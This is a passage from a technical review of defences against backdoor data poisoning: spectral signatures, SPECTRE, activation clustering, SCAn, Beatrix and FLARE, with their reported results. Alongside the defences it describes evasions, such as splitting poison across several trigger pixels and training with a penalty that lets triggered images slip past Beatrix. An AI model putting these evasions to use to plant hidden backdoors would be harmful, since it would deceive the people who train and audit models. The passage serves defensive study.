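These figures also indicate that the experiments didn't meet the condition in the guarantee. By the derivation above, the 6.2-unit shift in the birds' mean equals ε times the gap. If the figures come from the run with 500 aeroplanes, ε is 0.091 and the gap is about 68 units. The genuine birds have a standard deviation of about 17 along their widest direction, so the gap is at most 4.0σ, but the condition requires 8.1σ. For the cats, the gap is at most 5.6σ. Neither class meets the condition with 250 images either. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain why the method worked in these runs, although the covariance formula behind it does.

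Natural groups within a class can also add variance. The factor ε(1 − ε) in the formula is 0.09 for poison that makes up a tenth of the class, but 0.25 for a natural group that makes up half. Two equal natural groups therefore add as much variance as the poison when the gap between them is only 60% as wide as the poison's. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and trained networks with triggered automobiles labelled as pets. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. In eight more runs, with triggered pets labelled as automobiles, it left between zero and six poisoned images per run. Attack success after retraining never exceeded 0.3%.

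The result is encouraging, but the test was mild. Training a network to give cats and dogs the same label does little to keep them apart in its later layers. After reading the reply from Tran and colleagues, one conference reviewer of their paper still objected that they hadn't tried classes with strongly distinct subgroups or harmless outliers, or considered how an attacker might evade the method.

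### What the defender has to supply or assume

**An upper limit on the amount of poison.** The scores only rank the samples, so the defender has to decide how many to remove. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (*art.defences.detector.poison*) takes the expected share of poison, 33% by default, and a multiplier, 1.5 by default. Applied to each class, as in the original procedure, those defaults would remove about half of the data. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, argue that defenders are unlikely to know the true rate. They tested the method on networks that summarise computer code, using three kinds of trigger at three poisoning rates. In six of the nine cases, other settings did better than the usual ones, which include removing 1.5 times as many samples as were poisoned. In one of those six, with 5% of the dataset poisoned,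 the usual settings left attack success at 100%, while the best ones cut it to 4.3%. But Le and colleagues identified the best settings by measuring attack success after retraining, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

**The method relies on a clean majority.** When most of the class is clean, the class mean lies closer to the clean samples, so poisoned samples score higher on average. Along the direction between the clean and poisoned means, the gap adds ε²‖Δ‖² to the average clean score and (1 − ε)²‖Δ‖² to the average poisoned score. If half the class is poisoned (ε = ½), these amounts are equal, so even a wide gap doesn't make the averages differ. Above one half, clean samples tend to score higher and the method starts by deleting them. This would happen in the CIFAR-100 setting described earlier, where relabelled images make up five-sixths of the target class.

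Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, ran the method on CIFAR-10 with up to a tenth of the whole dataset poisoned. The results use AUROC, which is the chance that a random poisoned sample scores above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because Tamang ranks samples within each class before comparing them across the dataset, even a perfect detector would fall short of 1. The last column gives the maximum, worked out from the class sizes:

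| Poisoned share of the dataset | Poisoned share of the target class | AUROC | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.78 |

Most of the decline between the first two rows comes from the way the measure works. The collapse in the third row is real and occurs at the share the formula predicts. The backdoor worked well in those runs, with an attack success rate of 97.2%.

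The guarantee is also less reliable when much of the data is poisoned. Tran and colleagues state it for any ε below one half, but their proof omits a term equal to 2ε times the gap along v. Suppose ε = 0.3, σ = 1 and the gap is 4.47, which just meets the condition. If half of each group lies one unit above its own mean along the gap and half lies one unit below, the clean samples are 0.34 or 2.34 units from the class mean, and the poisoned ones are 2.13 or 4.13. Any threshold on this distance misclassifies at least half of one group.

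An attacker can give different groups of poisoned images different trigger pixels, then use all the pixels together at test time. If the groups shift the representation in different directions, no single direction captures them all. In the worked example, splitting the poison into two equal groups with gaps at right angles cuts the largest added variance from 2.25 to 1.25. Hayase and colleagues tested this attack with 500 images of trucks labelled "deer". The method removed 471 of them when they all shared one trigger pixel, but only 172 when they were split between two.

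Using more directions doesn't reliably solve this. When 1% of the dataset was poisoned, Le and colleagues found that scores based on ten or more directions left an average attack success rate of 10.8%, compared with 97.8% for three or fewer. At 5% and 10% poisoning, three or fewer did slightly better, but both did badly. The result at 1% fits the covariance formula, since rarer poison adds less variance and its direction therefore ranks lower.

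**The means must be far apart relative to the spread of the class.** If the two means coincide, as in the X-shaped example earlier, the third term vanishes and the poison can affect the covariance only through its own spread. Even when the means differ, the stretch this produces must exceed the natural variance of the clean samples in every other direction, and Hayase and colleagues found that it often doesn't. With a single trigger pixel, the method removed 103 of the poisoned trucks when there were 250, and none when there were 125. In the second case it discarded only genuine images, and the attack success rate rose from 63% to 83% after retraining.

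## What if ordinary variation hides the revealing direction?

Suppose the representations in one class have two coordinates, x and y. The clean samples follow a bell curve with a variance of 9 along x and 1 along y. Poisoned samples make up 5% of the class and have the same spread, but their mean is 5 units higher along y. By the covariance formula above, this gap adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 25 = 1.19 to the variance along y. The mixture has a variance of 9 along x and 2.19 along y, so the first principal direction is x, where the two groups look identical. A defender who removes the samples furthest out along x is picking at random, so about 95% of those removed will be clean.

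The poison in this example stands out along y, where the gap is five times the clean spread. The plain spectral method misses it only because the data varies more along x for ordinary reasons. *Whitening* corrects for this by rescaling the data so that a reference group has variance 1 in every direction. If the reference group has mean μ and covariance Σ, each representation r becomes Σ^(−1/2)(r − μ). With the clean samples as the reference, this divides distances along x by 3 and leaves distances along y unchanged.

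| Whitening | Mixture's variance along x | Mixture's variance along y | First principal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 2.19 | x |
| With the clean covariance | 1 | 2.19 | y |
| With the mixture's own covariance | 1 | 1 | None stands out |

After whitening with the clean covariance, removing the 7.5% of samples furthest out along y eliminates more than 99% of the poison and less than 3% of the clean samples. But the defender doesn't know the clean covariance. Substituting the covariance of the whole class fails because whitening with it gives every direction a variance of 1, including the direction that the poison had stretched.

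A weaker trace remains, because the poisoned mean is 3.2 rescaled units from the centre. In two dimensions, that is enough for a score based on total distance to rank most poisoned samples highly. But in 100 dimensions, the squared distance of clean samples averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14, so the poison's addition of about 10 is easily lost. The defender has to estimate the clean covariance from data that contain the poison.

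Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE to do this without a clean reference set when a class's revealing direction has low variance, as y does here. SPECTRE reduces the number of dimensions, estimates the mean and covariance of the clean samples, uses these estimates to whiten the class, and scores each sample.

### Keeping k dimensions

SPECTRE first projects the representations of a class onto their k largest principal directions. The estimator in the next step needs on the order of d²/ε² samples, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the fraction of samples that are poisoned. With all 4,096 dimensions and 5% poison, that is nearly 7 billion samples, but a CIFAR-10 class has about 5,000.

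The choice of k matters because this projection uses the mixture's principal directions. In the two-coordinate example, k = 1 would keep x and discard y, and no later step could recover the poison. When Hayase and colleagues split 31 poisoned images between two trigger pixels, k had to be at least 85 for the method to find most of them. But a large k adds low-variance directions in which the clean data have heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. Those values distort the estimate. In a clean-label attack with 500 images altered by a generative model, k had to be at most 55, and the method could fail completely at k = 60.

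### Estimating the clean covariance from mixed data

The estimator comes from the work of Diakonikolas and colleagues on robust statistics. It exploits the fact that poison changes the shape of the data as well as their variance. Once the variance of a bell curve is known, so is the expected number of points at every distance from the centre. Poison can inflate the variance along y, but the data along y then no longer match a bell curve with that variance. The procedure runs as follows:

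1. Split the samples into two halves, pair them off, subtract one member of each pair from the other and divide by √2. The differences have a mean of zero, and those between two clean samples have the clean covariance.
2. Compute the covariance of all the differences and discard any that are implausibly long for it.
3. Consider every quadratic formula in the coordinates, such as y² or xy. Find the one whose values vary most compared with what a bell curve with the current covariance would produce.
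4. If the excess is small, return the current covariance. Otherwise, discard the differences that give this formula its most extreme values, and go back to step 2.

The estimator distinguishes contamination from ordinary variation by comparing the average fourth power along each direction with the value for a bell curve of the same variance. In the example, 9.5% of the pairs contain one clean and one poisoned sample, and their differences lie around 3.5 units from zero along y. These pairs raise the average of y⁴ over all pairs to about 25, whereas a bell curve with a variance of 2.19 would give 14, so the estimator discards pairs with a large y². Along x, the variance is larger, but the average of x⁴ is 243, exactly the value for a bell curve with a variance of 9, so the estimator does not discard pairs with a large x².

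A similar filter then estimates the clean mean. It whitens the original samples with the estimated covariance and finds the direction in which their variance differs most from 1. It then removes the samples that lie too far out along that direction and repeats the process.

The guarantee assumes that the clean samples come from a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. Let Σ be the true clean covariance and Σ̂ the estimate. With enough samples, the following bound holds with a probability of at least 9/10:

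‖I − Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2)‖ = O(ε log(1/ε)),

where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The O hides a constant factor. The bound doesn't grow with the number of dimensions or with the distance between the groups. The error of the ordinary covariance, by contrast, grows with the square of that distance.

SPECTRE's experiments probably fall outside the guarantee. Even with k = 20 and 5% poison, d²/ε² is 160,000, about 30 times the number of samples in the class. This comparison is rough because the constants are unknown, but the theorem is more a reason to try the estimator than an assurance that it works here. Real representations also need not be Gaussian, and a small, distinctive group of genuine photographs could change the shape of the data much as poison does. For one three-pixel attack, Hayase and colleagues whitened the data with both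 the estimated covariance and the true clean covariance, and the poisoned samples stood apart in both cases.

### The quantum entropy score

After whitening, the simplest score is each sample's position along the new first principal direction. This works when the poison differs from the clean data in a single direction, but wastes information when it differs in several. Another simple score, the squared distance from the centre, counts every direction equally. SPECTRE uses a compromise called the quantum entropy score, or QUE score. Let h be a whitened representation and S the average of hhᵀ over the class. The score is

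τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1)).

Here ‖S‖ is the largest variance of S in any direction, Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries, and exp is the matrix exponential, which applies the ordinary exponential to a matrix's eigenvalues and keeps its eigenvectors. A direction with variance λ therefore gets a weight of exp(α(λ − 1)/(‖S‖ − 1)). Directions with a variance of 1, as clean data should have, get a weight of 1, and the direction with the largest variance gets e^α.

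When α = 0, all the weights are equal and the score is the squared distance divided by k. As α grows, the most stretched direction takes over. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives that direction a weight of about 55. If there are 60 directions and the other 59 have a variance of 1, it accounts for 48% of the total weight. They compared several values by counting the poisoned images left after removal:

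| Attack | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | Top direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 images, one trigger pixel | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| 250 images, two trigger pixels | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| 62 images, three trigger pixels | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the last attack, the poisoned samples varied strongly in only one direction, and counting all directions equally diluted that signal. In the attack with 500 images, the poisoned samples varied in many directions, and the top direction was 35.7 degrees from the line joining the group means. A defender can't know in advance which case applies, so an intermediate α is the safer choice.

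### Choosing k and the target class

SPECTRE chooses k without knowing which samples are poisoned. For each k, it removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned samples and computes the covariance of the samples that remain. It then uses that covariance to whiten the whole class, including the removed samples, and takes the average QUE score. If the removal caught the poisoned samples, the covariance is nearly clean, so those samples lie far out after whitening and raise the average. If the removal missed them, they still affect the covariance, and whitening hides them again. SPECTRE keeps the k with the highest average.

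To test this rule, Hayase and colleagues compared it with two fixed values and with the best k for each attack, which they could find only because they knew which images were poisoned:

| Choice of k | Average share of poison removed | Lowest share in any attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Best k for each attack | 98.6% | 90.3% |
| Highest average score | 98.2% | 87.1% |

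SPECTRE uses the same rule to pick the target class. It runs the search on every class and chooses the combination of class and k with the highest average score. The rule identified the correct class in every attack with a success rate above 33%. SPECTRE therefore removes samples from only one class, whereas the plain method removes them from all ten. But some class always has the highest average, so SPECTRE selects one even when the dataset contains no poison.

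The defender still has to specify how much of the training data is poisoned, because both the estimator and the removal step use that figure. Hayase and colleagues gave the method the true value. Results changed little once the method had removed at least as many samples as were poisoned, so removing too many seems less harmful than removing too few.

### How the defence performs as the poison gets rarer

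The main test uses the trucks labelled "deer" again, with one trigger pixel. Hayase and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images and retrained the network after each defence:

| Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Removed by the plain method | Attack success after retraining | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
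| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 51.9% | 59 | 0.0% |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 2.3% | 30 | 0.0% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.0% |

When about 64 to 256 images are poisoned, the attack often works and the plain method fails to stop it, while SPECTRE finds nearly all the poisoned images. SPECTRE misses all of them when there are only 15, but 15 are too few to create a working backdoor. This suggests that a defender can miss a few poisoned images and still prevent the backdoor.

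The plain method increased attack success with both 62 and 125 poisoned images. Discarding genuine deer raised the poisoned share of the class only slightly, from 2.4% to 2.5% with 125 images. That seems too small to explain a rise of 21 percentage points in attack success. Hayase and colleagues trained one network on each poisoned dataset and one after each defence, so part of the rise may be chance variation between training runs.

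SPECTRE also did well when the attacker divided 500 poisoned images among three trigger pixels. Without a defence, this attack succeeded 99.0% of the time. The plain method removed 147 of the poisoned images and left attack success at 97.0%, while SPECTRE removed 486 and reduced it to zero. Another attack used a faint wave pattern across the whole picture as its trigger and succeeded 74.4% of the time with only 62 poisoned images. SPECTRE removed all 62, while the plain method removed none.

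To check that robust estimation was responsible, Hayase and colleagues repeated 18 attacks with parts of the method left out. The full method removed at least 98% of the poison in every attack. In the single-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, it removed 124, compared with 51 when whitening used the mixture's covariance and none without whitening. Across the attacks, whitening with the mixture's covariance removed anywhere from none to all of the poison, so the weaker trace described above is sometimes enough.

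Hayase and colleagues write in their published abstract that SPECTRE can completely remove the backdoor whenever one of the benchmark attacks succeeds, but their appendix contains exceptions. They repeated the pixel attacks on nine other pairs of source and target classes. With one trigger pixel, SPECTRE removed at least 118 of 125 poisoned images for every pair. With three pixels, it removed at most one of 125 for three of the pairs. For dogs labelled "cat", attack success was 53.3% without a defence and 66.8% after retraining. They suspect that in such cases the network merges the representations of poisoned and clean images before the layer they examined.

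### A proof that robust whitening helps

*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) gave the first theoretical justification for this kind of defence. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model without handing over their data, and some may be malicious. The server filters clients instead of samples, but the paper's theorem also applies to samples in ordinary training.

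It assumes that clean and poisoned representations each follow a Gaussian distribution, and that the poisoned group's variance is at most ξ times the clean variance in every direction, with ξ below 1. Let Δ be the gap between the group means and ρ = ‖Σ^(−1/2)Δ‖ the length of that gap after whitening with the clean covariance. If

ρ ≥ c√(log(1/ε) + ξ)

for a suitable constant c, and there are enough samples, then filtering reduces the poisoned share from ε to at most a constant times ε^m, with a probability of 9/10. The power m can be as large as the defender likes, but a larger m requires a larger c. The number of samples required is on the order of d²/ε³, even more than the estimator's own guarantee demands.

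The logarithm comes from the error in the estimated covariance. After whitening, the gap adds about ερ² to the variance in its direction, while the estimation error can change the variance in other directions by about ε log(1/ε). The gap's direction therefore has the largest variance when ρ² is sufficiently larger than log(1/ε).

This is a much weaker condition than the one Tran and colleagues proved for the plain method. Their condition compares the gap with the largest variance in any direction, whereas ρ compares it with the clean spread along the gap. The gap they require also grows faster as the poison gets rarer. When the poisoned share falls from 10% to 1%, their required gap becomes 3.2 times as wide, while the one required by the new condition becomes at most 1.4 times as wide, apart from changes in the constant.

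Wang and colleagues also constructed a case in which only robust whitening works. The clean data have the same large variance in every direction except one, where the variance is small, and all the poisoned samples sit at a single point along that direction. Without whitening, the first principal direction can be almost at right angles to the poison, so the poisoned samples appear near the centre and the filter removes clean ones. Whitening with the mixture's own covariance makes the variance equal in every direction, so the first principal direction is effectively random and, with many dimensions, almost certainly far from the poison's direction. Robust whitening succeeds because the gap satisfies the theorem's condition.

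Filtering well in one round doesn't protect a model that keeps training. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 15% malicious clients, Wang and colleagues applied SPECTRE to each client's average representation in every round, and attack success still reached 75.8%. A few malicious clients escaped the filter each time, and their effects built up. The researchers reduced attack success to 1.4% by adding a second model, which they trained only on clients that passed the filter and stopped training before it could learn the backdoor.

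### Independent tests with poor results

*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested SPECTRE on distilled datasets, in which a handful of synthetic images replace thousands of real ones. Across 16 combinations of dataset, network and distillation method, SPECTRE classified between 20% and 100% of the images correctly. On one dataset, STL10, it never exceeded 50%, the score expected from guessing. But half the images in the target class were poisoned, and the class was tiny (a distilled version of CIFAR-10 may have ten images per class). Robust estimation needs a clean majority and many samples, so these results mainly show how SPECTRE performs when it has neither.

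The same problem may explain some of the results in *SCR*. Yang and colleagues found that SPECTRE flagged an average of 86.0% of poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 but only 66.1% on Tiny ImageNet. One attack on Tiny ImageNet blended a faint pattern into 1% of the dataset's 100,000 images. Each class has 500 training images, so the 1,000 poisoned images outnumbered the genuine ones in the target class two to one. SPECTRE flagged 50.8% of the poisoned images and 0.5% of the clean ones, or about 495 clean images. If those all came from the target class, SPECTRE flagged nearly every genuine image in it.

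SPECTRE's failures in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) are harder to excuse because the poisoning rates were low. The paper introduces a rival detector and compares it with SPECTRE on two datasets. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE found at least 77.8% of the poisoned samples in each of 11 attacks. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, it found at least 98% in four of nine attacks, 39.1% in another, and none in the remaining four: one that slightly warps the image, TaCT, and two designed to make poisoned representations resemble clean ones.

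The paper attributes the difference to how well the two groups separate, which varies by dataset. But SPECTRE would also have detected none of the poison in all three repetitions if it had inspected the wrong classes. Some evidence for this is that the plain spectral method found 98.7% of the TaCT poison on the same traffic signs, though it also discarded 25.3% of the clean samples. SPECTRE also discarded 7.5% of the samples in an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and 3.1% in an unpoisoned GTSRB.

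## Can clustering separate the two groups inside one class?

The spectral methods require the defender to decide how many samples to remove. A clustering method splits the class into groups, so the split determines what to remove. The defender still has to decide whether the split separates poisoned samples from clean ones and, if so, which group is poisoned.

### Splitting every class in two

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, described the simplest method of this kind. They assume that poisoned and clean samples with the same label form separate clusters in the last hidden layer, and that poison makes up less than half of the class. The method needs no clean reference set:

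1. Train a network on the untrusted data and record the last hidden layer's activations for every training sample.
2. Sort the samples by class and reduce each class to 10 dimensions with independent component analysis, which finds directions along which the samples vary independently of one another.
3. Split each class in two with k-means. This algorithm assigns every sample to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the mean of its samples, and repeats until nothing changes.
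4. Judge whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters for any class, poisoned or not. One test compares the clusters' sizes. Clean classes tend to split roughly in half, so a much smaller cluster is suspicious. Another test uses the silhouette score, which compares each sample's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the other. A score near 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. Their test that takes the most computation trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify that cluster's samples. They divide the number of samples classified as their given label by the number classified as the most common other label, and treat a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison.

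On MNIST, with a tenth of each class poisoned, k-means put 99.97% of samples in the correct group. Clustering the raw pixels managed only 58.6%. The method made no mistakes on a traffic-sign dataset, or on film reviews in which the trigger was a signature at the end of the text. Deciding whether a class contained poison at all was harder:

| Class | Smaller cluster, with poison / without | Silhouette score, with poison / without | Reclassification ratio, with poison / without |
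|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.35 |
| Digit 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.47 |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 merged | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 23.74 |
| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |
| Negative film reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

The silhouette score for the warning-sign class was the same with and without poison. The size test is little better for that class, since the poisoned cluster held 29% of it and the smaller cluster in a clean class of 4s held 30%. Only the reclassification ratio distinguished every poisoned class from every clean one, but it depends on the poisoned samples being mislabeled. Clean-label poisoned samples are labeled correctly, so a network trained without them may well predict the labels they already have.

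Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to test whether natural subgroups would cause k-means to missort samples. With poison taken from the digits 4, 5 and 6, k-means still sorted 99.9% of samples correctly. But this was a mild test, for the same reason as the merged "pets" class in the spectral experiments, as Chen and colleagues themselves suspect.

Clustering is less reliable when the two groups overlap. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that even a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 leaves them poorly separated. With the natural triggers in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, silhouette scores for sets of clean images overlapped with those for sets that included triggered images, and many clean sets scored high. If poison makes up most of a class, as in the CIFAR-100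 setting described earlier, the size test flags the genuine images as poisoned.

### One bell curve or two?

Tang and colleagues designed SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer) for groups that overlap. They treat a representation as the sum of two parts, r = μ + e. The identity μ is the same for every sample of a class, while the variation e covers differences such as lighting and pose. They assume that e follows the same Gaussian distribution, with covariance S, in every class. In face recognition, for example, a smile should change one person's representation in much the same way as another's. Under this model, a poisoned class has two identities instead of the one found in a clean class.

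1. Estimate S from a clean reference set that covers many classes.
2. In each class of the training data, assign the samples to two groups at random. Compute the mean of each group, move every sample to the group with the nearer mean, and repeat until the groups settle. The squared distance from r to a mean μ is (r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ), so this is in effect k-means on data whitened with S.
3. Compare how well one Gaussian and two Gaussians with the same covariance explain the class.

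The comparison is a likelihood ratio, which simplifies to

J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ)].

The sum runs over the samples in the class, μ is the mean of the whole class, and μⱼ is the mean of the group to which r belongs. J therefore measures how much closer the samples lie to their own group's mean than to the common one. If one group makes up a fraction ε of n samples and the gap between the means is Δ, J is about

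nε(1 − ε)ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ.

This is the extra variance from the covariance formula again, measured after whitening and multiplied by n.

J is also large for clean classes, because splitting any set of samples down the middle brings them closer to their group's mean. For a single Gaussian, J is about 0.64n, or 3,200 in a class of 5,000. If poison makes up 5% of such a class and the gap is 5 after whitening, separating the poison from the clean samples gives a J of about 5,900. At 1% poison, J is only 1,200, so the best split would cut the clean samples in half instead of separating out the poison.

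Tang and colleagues therefore compare each class with the others:

J* = |J − median(J)| / (1.4826 × MAD(J)).

The median is over all classes, and MAD is the median distance of the classes' J values from that median. (They first rescale J by constants that cancel here.) They report a class as poisoned if J* exceeds e², about 7.39.

SCAn was tested on TaCT, an attack with cover samples from the same paper, using 1,376 backdoored networks for traffic signs, 320 for CIFAR-10, and a reference set of 1,000 clean images. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the target classes, activation clustering also flagged 77.5% of the clean traffic-sign classes and 21.1% of the clean CIFAR-10 classes, while SCAn flagged 0.15% of the clean traffic-sign classes and no clean CIFAR-10 classes. Against ordinary attacks without cover samples, neither method raised any false alarms at the same detection rate.

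Natural subgroups can raise J* in clean classes. In a large face dataset, it was higher for classes that mixed baby and adult photographs than for other clean classes, though still well below the values for poisoned ones. An attacker can also raise the median by targeting many classes. With a reference set equal to 1% of the training data, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when eight triggers had different targets. When 21 of the 43 traffic-sign classes were targets, it needed a reference set of 18%. Once most classes are targets, the comparison with the median fails.

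A poisoned majority within one class is less of a problem. Swapping ε and 1 − ε doesn't change J, so SCAn can still flag the class, but J can't be used to tell which group is poisoned. When Tang and colleagues use SCAn to screen incoming images, they treat the group with fewer known clean images as malicious.

### Groups with the same mean

If the two means coincide, Δ is zero and J contains no trace of the poison. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* that *dynamic* attacks come close to this. These attacks use a generator to produce a different trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image generally doesn't work on another. The attacker trains the generator together with the network, which takes more control than poisoning a dataset. SCAn also assumes that features follow a bell curve, but Ma and colleagues found that about 60% of the features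 in a network attacked this way didn't.

Their detector, Beatrix, looks at how activations occur together. A convolutional layer produces a set of channels, each a grid of activations over the image. If v has one row per channel, the *Gram matrix*

G = vvᵀ

contains, for every pair of channels, the sum over all positions of the product of their activations. The X-shaped example from earlier shows why products help. If the lines cross at the origin, the product of a dot's two coordinates is positive for clean dots on the rising diagonal and negative for poisoned dots on the falling one, although both groups have the same mean. In general, the average of rrᵀ over a group is μμᵀ + Σ, so it can differ between groups when either the means or the covariances do. Beatrix also computes versions in which each activation is first raised to a power, usually up to the fourth, to emphasise strong activations.

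Beatrix scores samples against a clean reference set, by default 30 images per class, instead of clustering them. For every entry of the Gram matrices, it takes the median over the clean images and allows a range of 10 median absolute deviations on either side. A sample's score is the average amount by which its entries fall outside these ranges, relative to the limits. The defender sets the score threshold so that, for example, 95% of clean images pass. To find the target class, Beatrix compares the flagged and unflagged samples of each class with a statistical test that assumes no particular distribution.

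Ma and colleagues compared the methods on the task of naming the target class. The F1 scores below combine the share of target classes found with the share of flagged classes that really were targets:

| Method | Fixed trigger, traffic signs | Fixed trigger, CIFAR-10 | Dynamic trigger, traffic signs | Dynamic trigger, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 92.5% | 79.1% | 11.1% | 42.1% |
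| SCAn | 96.2% | 91.4% | 36.9% | 47.1% |
| Beatrix | 96.8% | 92.7% | 91.1% | 90.9% |

Against the dynamic attack on traffic signs, activation clustering found 32 of the 43 target classes but also flagged about 500 clean classes. Beatrix found every target class in the CIFAR-10 test with dynamic triggers and raised two false alarms, but that test covered only ten networks. The Beatrix paper's abstract gives 36.9% as the best earlier result, but a method that judges whole networks instead of classes scored 69.4% on the same attack.

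Since the score depends only on the reference images, a poisoned majority doesn't distort it. A natural subgroup might distort it if none of the 30 reference images came from that subgroup. A more serious weakness is that an attacker who controls training can add a penalty for differences between the Gram matrices of poisoned and clean images. On CIFAR-10, a moderate penalty reduced the share of triggered images that Beatrix caught to 51.7%, at a false positive rate of 1%. The attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time, and clean accuracy was 89.8%, about four points lower than without the penalty. A stronger penalty cut detection to 14.0%, but clean accuracy fell to 69.5%. Ma and colleagues stress the accuracy lost with the stronger penalty, but the moderate one already gets about half of the triggered images past the detector with a much smaller loss.

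### Searching for the right layers

Activation clustering, SCAn and Beatrix each examine a chosen layer, but *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that no single layer suits every attack. In an *all-to-all* attack, the trigger moves each class to the next one. When the trigger in such an attack was a patch, the clean and poisoned groups separated in the sixth and tenth layers, but the separation faded in deeper layers.

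FLARE therefore clusters the whole dataset at once, using activations from all layers, and needs no clean reference set. It assumes that poisoned samples form a tighter cluster than clean ones, because they share a trigger.

1. Train a network on the suspect data. For each image, take the most abnormal activation in every channel of every layer, whether unusually high or unusually low. The network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations during training, already store the mean and variance needed to judge this.
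2. Join these values into one long vector per image and compress it with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
3. Cluster the images by density. The algorithm, HDBSCAN, gradually raises the density λ that a cluster must have (λ is 1 divided by a distance between neighbours) and records when clusters break up. A cluster that appears at λₛ and breaks up at λₑ has a stability of λₑ − λₛ.
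4. Check the larger branch of the resulting tree. Deep layers pull the classes apart, which can break the clean images into many clusters. If no large cluster within the first few splits has a stability above a threshold, by default 0.02, drop the last remaining layer and return to step 2.
5. Divide the dataset at the first split and treat the more stable of the two clusters as poisoned.

Hou and colleagues tested FLARE against 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the dataset poisoned. It found at least 95.8% of the poisoned images in 21 of the attacks and never flagged more than 0.3% of the clean ones. In the remaining attack, an untargeted one that slightly warps the image, it found 80.5%. Removing the layer search in one test raised the false positive rate from zero to 20.15%.

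FLARE's stability threshold has to be chosen carefully. Hou and colleagues varied it on five attacks. Values from 0.01 to 0.03 worked for all five, but at 0.04 FLARE flagged 33.9% of the clean images in a clean-label attack, and at 0.05 it flagged 40.7% of them in an all-to-all attack.

A method that works on the whole dataset does not need most of the target class to be clean. In an extreme case, the clean-label attack poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 images, which is as many as the target class contains. Activation clustering found none of the poisoned images, and FLARE found all of them. But removing them seems to have left no training images of that class, and the retrained network's clean accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 94.2% for a network trained on clean data.

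Step 5 always labels one cluster as poison, so it removes some images even from a clean dataset. The loss was 0.01% on CIFAR-10 and 2.9% on Tiny ImageNet. A natural group of nearly identical photographs might well form the tighter cluster. Hou and colleagues tested no poisoning rate below 2% of the dataset, or 1,000 images, which is twice as many as in the largest single-pixel attack in the SPECTRE experiments.

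### Clustering without a network's representations

Many security products use ensembles of decision trees, which have no hidden layers to examine, so *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) clusters the input features instead. The classifiers label network traffic or program files as harmless or malicious. The clean-label attacks aim to make the classifier accept malicious samples as harmless, so the defender only has to search the training samples labeled harmless. The defender has no clean reference set, because experts would have to verify one by hand.

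Severi and colleagues look for a subspace in which the poisoned samples stand out. They assume that the attacker puts the trigger in features that strongly influence the classifier, and they use a decision tree to find those features. The tree sorts samples through a series of questions about single features, each chosen to leave groups with less mixed labels. Entropy measures how mixed the labels are, and the features that reduce it most form the subspace. This selects 4 of about 1,100 features for network traffic and 16 of about 2,300 for program files. Poisoned samples have similar trigger values in these features, so they should lie close together.

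A density-based algorithm then divides the harmless samples into clusters, about 700 in one experiment. Severi and colleagues assume that the largest cluster is clean and train a model on it together with all the malicious samples. They measure the model's average error on each remaining cluster, add the 5% of clusters with the lowest error to the training data, and train again. Poisoned clusters should keep a high error and therefore be among the last in line to be added. They stop once they have added 80% of the clusters. The defender can discard the rest, or *patch* them by replacing their most important features with values from the added samples.

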